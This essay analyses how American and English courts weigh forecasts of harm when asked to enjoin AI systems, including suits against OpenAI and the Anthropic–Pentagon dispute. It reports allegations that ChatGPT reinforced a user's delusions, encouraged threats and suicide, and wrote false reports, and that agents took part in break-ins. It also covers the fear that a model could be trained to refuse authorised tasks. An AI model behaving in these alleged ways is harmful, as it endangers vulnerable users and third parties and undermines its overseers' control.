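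Requiring a minimum probability of harm protects defendants against claimants who make up for weak evidence by describing a bigger disaster. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. If the size of the loss could make up for any lack of probability, they would have had to win. An appeals court rejected their case in 2010 because a speculative fear did not give them the right to sue.

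Federal judges also distrust predictions of harm that depend on many uncertain steps. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers and journalists feared that the government would intercept their calls to people abroad. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue because their injury depended on five assumptions, including that officials would target their foreign contacts and that a secret court would approve. Someone who fears that an unknown criminal will jailbreak a model and attack their hospital would have similar difficulty showing that they can sue.

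A state can meet the standard more easily because it sues on behalf of many people. Suppose 30,000 children use a chatbot and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm before the trial. No family could show that its own child is likely to be seriously harmed, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one child will be is about 95 per cent. The judge would still have to weigh the three expected injuries against the burden of the order on everyone else.

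### When a promise to stop is enough

A developer that is sued over a function can switch it off and argue that a court order is no longer needed. American courts are suspicious of this, because the developer could switch it back on once the case is dismissed. Under the doctrine of voluntary cessation, a defendant that wants the case dismissed must make it "absolutely clear" that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to resume.

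A defendant's promise to stop can end a lawsuit, depending on its wording. In *Already v. Nike* (2013), Nike irrevocably promised not to sue a smaller company over that company's current shoes or close copies of them, and the Supreme Court held that this ended the case. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off its No Fly List and declared that it would not put him back on the basis of the information it then had. The Court let his case continue because officials could still list him again if he did the same things in future.

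When a defendant has stopped the disputed conduct, it is easier for the claimant to continue the lawsuit than to win an injunction, which requires showing a real danger that the conduct will return. In *United States v. W. T. Grant* (1953), a man who sat on the boards of competing companies resigned from some of them after the government sued. The Supreme Court refused to treat the case as over, but upheld the trial judge's decision not to issue an injunction. It told judges to consider whether the defendant's promise not to resume the conduct is sincere, how effectively the defendant has stopped, and the nature of its past violations. A developer's promise can therefore prevent an injunction even if it doesn't end the lawsuit. State courts have their own versions of these rules.

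### The English injunction against feared harm

English judges can grant an injunction, called *quia timet* (Latin for "because he fears"), before anyone has done anything wrong. The judge asks whether there is a strong probability that the defendant will otherwise infringe the claimant's rights, and whether the harm would be so grave that an injunction at the moment of the infringement, followed by damages, would come too late.

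In *Fletcher v. Bealey* (1885), a paper maker wanted to stop a chemical company from piling up waste beside the river that supplied his mill, because a harmful liquid would eventually seep out. The judge refused because the liquid might not escape for years, and by then somebody might have found a way to make it harmless. The paper maker could sue again if the danger became imminent. A developer whose better filter will be ready in ten days could also argue that a fix may arrive before the harm, but this argument would be much weaker if attackers already had a jailbreak.

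English courts have said that the required probability depends on the circumstances, although "strong probability" sounds stricter than the American "likely". For a provisional order before trial, they usually ask only whether there is a serious question to decide and which ruling would cause less injustice if it proved wrong. A provisional order can therefore be easier to get from an English court than from an American one.

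### The order to keep one ChatGPT account blocked

In April 2026 a woman asked a California court in San Francisco to keep her former boyfriend off ChatGPT. She said the chatbot had fuelled his delusions about her, encouraged him to send her death threats, and written false clinical reports portraying her as dangerous, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. He had just left a mental health facility, and she expected him to use ChatGPT again to plan violence.

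OpenAI suspended the man's account on 8 April, and the woman sued the next day. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts only until the court can hold a fuller hearing. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), OpenAI had to keep the account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer injunction. The company also had to give her lawyers his chat logs within four days.

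This was an easy case for several reasons. The woman had identified both the possible victim and the person she feared. Police had arrested him in January on charges of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, though a court found him unfit to stand trial. The judge only had to predict that one man might continue what he was accused of doing. The order required almost nothing of OpenAI because the account was already suspended, and no other customer lost anything. Anyone with access to OpenAI's records could check whether the account was locked.

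OpenAI's voluntary suspension of the account could have been a reason to refuse the order, but if the woman's allegations are true, OpenAI could have lifted it overnight, and a court order was much safer. She alleged that OpenAI's automated system had already deactivated the account in August 2025, under the category "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that an employee had restored it a day later. She also said that OpenAI had failed to act on a notice of abuse she had sent. OpenAI said that it suspended the account when it first learned of the situation.

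The order did not remove all the danger, because the man could open an account under another name or use another company's chatbot. An order protecting every possible victim of every delusional user would have been far harder to justify, because the judge would have needed to know how often ChatGPT reinforces such delusions and how many harmless users a stricter filter would affect.

### Florida's motion against OpenAI

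Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accused them of deceiving consumers and creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with public health or safety. Uthmeier alleged that ChatGPT had helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children dependent on it. He said tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in Florida were under 13.

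On 28 September he asked the state court for a temporary injunction. The table lists the terms he wanted, as reported in *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), and how easily a court could check each one.

| Term | What it concerns | How a court could check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT | Deployed system | With test accounts, though age checks make mistakes |
| Collect no data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards | Deployed system | From the company's records |
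| Stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy | Marketing of a deployed system | By reading the advertisements |
| Make the chatbot seem less human, for example in its use of "I" | Deployed system | By using it |
| Stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged | Deployed system | Only with design documents or experiments |
| Develop no new models without independent safeguards | Development | Only after someone has defined what counts as a safeguard |

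Most of the terms would restrict a product already in use, and a judge could grant some of them with little prediction of future harm. The advertisements already exist, so the court can compare them with what OpenAI knew. The order on first-person language may be harder to defend, because OpenAI could argue that it restricts speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech, but the ruling came early in a lawsuit against Character.AI and left the question open.

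To support the ban on new models, Uthmeier cited the attacks on Hugging Face and the software service RubyGems, attempts to hack US government websites, and the access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that, according to the motion, some incidents happened without OpenAI's knowledge. These incidents make further break-ins plausible, but they give less support for stopping all new models, because a narrower order that kept agents off the internet during training and tests would block the same route to harm.

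Uthmeier also used OpenAI's own words against it. In the motion, he called this a rare case in which the defendants had "publicly endorsed" the injunction and had asked the government "to tie them to the mast". In a video quoted in *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* (Walker and Lotz, 2026), he said that Altman could join the request "if Sam Altman meant what he said about slowing down". This is a good argument about hardship, because a company that has called for a slower pace can't easily claim that slowing down would ruin it. But OpenAI had called for national rules that would also bind its competitors, which is different from agreeing to stop alone.

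OpenAI said it had already paused training new models, as it had announced on the Friday before the motion. If the judge treats the pause as a reason to refuse an injunction, the rules on voluntary cessation will matter. The pause was to last until OpenAI was confident in its new safeguards, so it was closer to the government's declaration in *Fikre* than to Nike's irrevocable promise. OpenAI restarted training three days after Uthmeier filed, though without live internet access. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

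### How delay weakens a claim of urgency

Someone who claims that harm is imminent but waits months to ask for a court order has to explain the delay. In July 2026 xAI asked a federal court to suspend a Minnesota law against AI tools that make "nudified" pictures of people. The judge refused a temporary order, and xAI's delay counted against its claim of urgency. The refusal did not settle whether the law was valid. The Jakarta Post reported that an appeals court blocked the law in the autumn.

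Florida waited 119 days after its complaint to file its motion. It has a partial excuse, because OpenAI had moved the case to federal court. In July the state called OpenAI's arguments for the move "frivolous" and an attempt at delay, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on 10 September that a federal judge had sent the case back. Uthmeier filed his motion 18 days after that report. OpenAI can answer that the state could have asked the federal court for an emergency order while the case was there.

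The delay weakens some of Florida's requests more than others. The state already knew about the alleged harm to children in June. The Hugging Face attack happened in July, and several of the other incidents became public in September, so the state could hardly have relied on them earlier.

Judges have to be careful about counting delay against claimants, who also use the time to gather evidence. If every week of waiting counts against them, they will go to court with a weaker forecast of harm. A fair judge would ask when the claimant first had enough evidence to act and what it did after that.

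### The lawsuits of October and November 2026

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each state sued in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok.

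| Claimants | What they want for deployed systems | What they want for new models |
|---|---|---|
| Eight states | Changes to how ChatGPT works, especially with young users; no misleading safety claims; in some suits, deletion of minors' data | No models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values |
| Four nonprofits | Nothing: existing products would stay in service | No development or release of new models by the five companies |

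The states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging, so it reinforces delusions and helps users plan violence (Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026). They also want penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. No court has yet established any of these allegations (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). OpenAI said that no system is perfect and that it had introduced protections for different ages (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026).

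The demand about self-improving models would be very difficult to enforce. American courts generally require an injunction to describe clearly what the defendant must not do, and researchers have not agreed on a test for whether a model is aligned with human values. A judge in Iowa also cannot limit such an order to Iowa, because OpenAI can block children in one state from using ChatGPT but can't stop developing a model for only one state. If the eight courts disagreed, the strictest order would in effect apply to the whole country.

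The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their own property, including computers, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Because the nonprofits sued all five companies together, a court could reduce the danger more than it could by stopping only one, and no defendant could object that the other four would overtake it. Companies outside the case, including those in China, would continue.

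The nonprofits face obstacles that the states do not. A private claimant under this California law must have lost money or property, although the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can count resources it spent responding to the unlawful conduct. If the nonprofits ask for a preliminary injunction, they would normally have to provide security for the losses a mistaken order would cause. The four nonprofits probably could not cover even a small part of what five of the world's largest AI developers might lose.

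### How two courts judged the Pentagon's fears about Anthropic

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, two courts had to assess a prediction of how a developer would behave. The American military was already using Claude, and the Pentagon wanted permission to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late February and early March 2026 the government told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

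Anthropic sued in two places because the Pentagon had used two laws. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favours the Pentagon, explains that one law deals mainly with hostile or malicious conduct. The other covers any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of the technology.

Both courts first weighed the harm of waiting. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the measures before her, finding that they could "cripple Anthropic", according to AP's *Federal judge temporarily blocks the Pentagon from branding AI firm Anthropic*. The injunction put little burden on the military because it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026). On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the exclusion under the second law. The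 Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the judges as seeing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", which they weighed against interfering with military purchases during a war.

Anthropic had given the appeals court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The rulings differ partly because the measures before Lin were wider and affected contractors' business with Anthropic even when that business had nothing to do with the military.

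In her final ruling of 27 August, Lin examined the fear that Anthropic would sabotage Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three measures had been taken. The officials had relied on the idea that Anthropic had a back door into Claude once the military had installed it. By August nobody disputed that Anthropic had no such access, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that it could not trust the company.

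Lin compared the officials' stated fear with their behaviour, so she did not have to predict what Anthropic would do. A few days before the measures, the defence secretary had proposed using a law that treats a company as essential to national security. Afterwards, the Pentagon kept negotiating and told Anthropic the two sides were "very close". Lin concluded that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for its criticism and had no "articulable basis" for expecting sabotage. She also found no urgency that justified acting before the company had a chance to respond.

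On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, but it considered a different forecast. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised. His main evidence was Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into the model. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

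Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that a company that openly enforces its own restrictions does not pose the kind of risk the law covers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

The lack of a back door was strong evidence against the fear that Anthropic would sabotage a model after delivery. It did not address the fear that the court in Washington accepted, because Anthropic can train a model to refuse certain tasks before handing it over. The courts also considered different questions. The appeals judges only had to decide whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable under a broad law, so their ruling does not establish that Anthropic was likely to do what the Pentagon feared. A government agency defending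 its own decision this way needs a much weaker forecast of harm than a private claimant asking a judge to halt a system.

### What judges can and cannot decide quickly

A court can act quickly on a forecast about an identified person, company or function that has already caused a similar problem. It can also test a categorical claim and check whether the people making a forecast behave as if they believe it. It struggles much more to assess a 2 per cent chance of a huge loss, the behaviour of a model that nobody has trained yet, or what attackers could do with other tools. In those cases the judge has to choose between experts, and a short hearing could settle few of the facts.

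Critics of judicial halts argue that judges have no testing staff and see only the evidence that the parties choose to present. The hospitals or programmers who would lose the system may have nobody in court to speak for them. Judges often respond by deferring to the officials who seem to know most, as in *Winter*. If the developer is the only party with technical knowledge, similar deference would mean accepting its assurances.

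Supporters can reply that a judge has powers other outsiders lack. Kahn ordered OpenAI to hand over private chat logs within four days, and the government gave up its back-door theory once Anthropic could challenge it in court. A judge can also appoint an independent expert, and loses no revenue when a system goes out of service.

The law professor Eric Johnson suggested in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that judges faced with science they cannot assess should examine the people behind the safety claim. Judges can ask whether the experts made obvious errors, ignored earlier warnings or had jobs that depended on the answer. This works well for exposing an unreliable assurance, but the judge still won't know how dangerous the system is, because a biased expert may still be right.

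Judges can reduce the problem by issuing a narrower order than the claimant wants. In Florida, for example, the judge could refuse to ban new models but bar OpenAI from giving a model live internet access during training until a named expert has tested its isolation. The expert could report within 30 days, and the order could expire after 60 unless the state showed that a danger remained. The judge would still need a legal basis for regulating training that takes place outside Florida, and the state's consumer law may not provide one.
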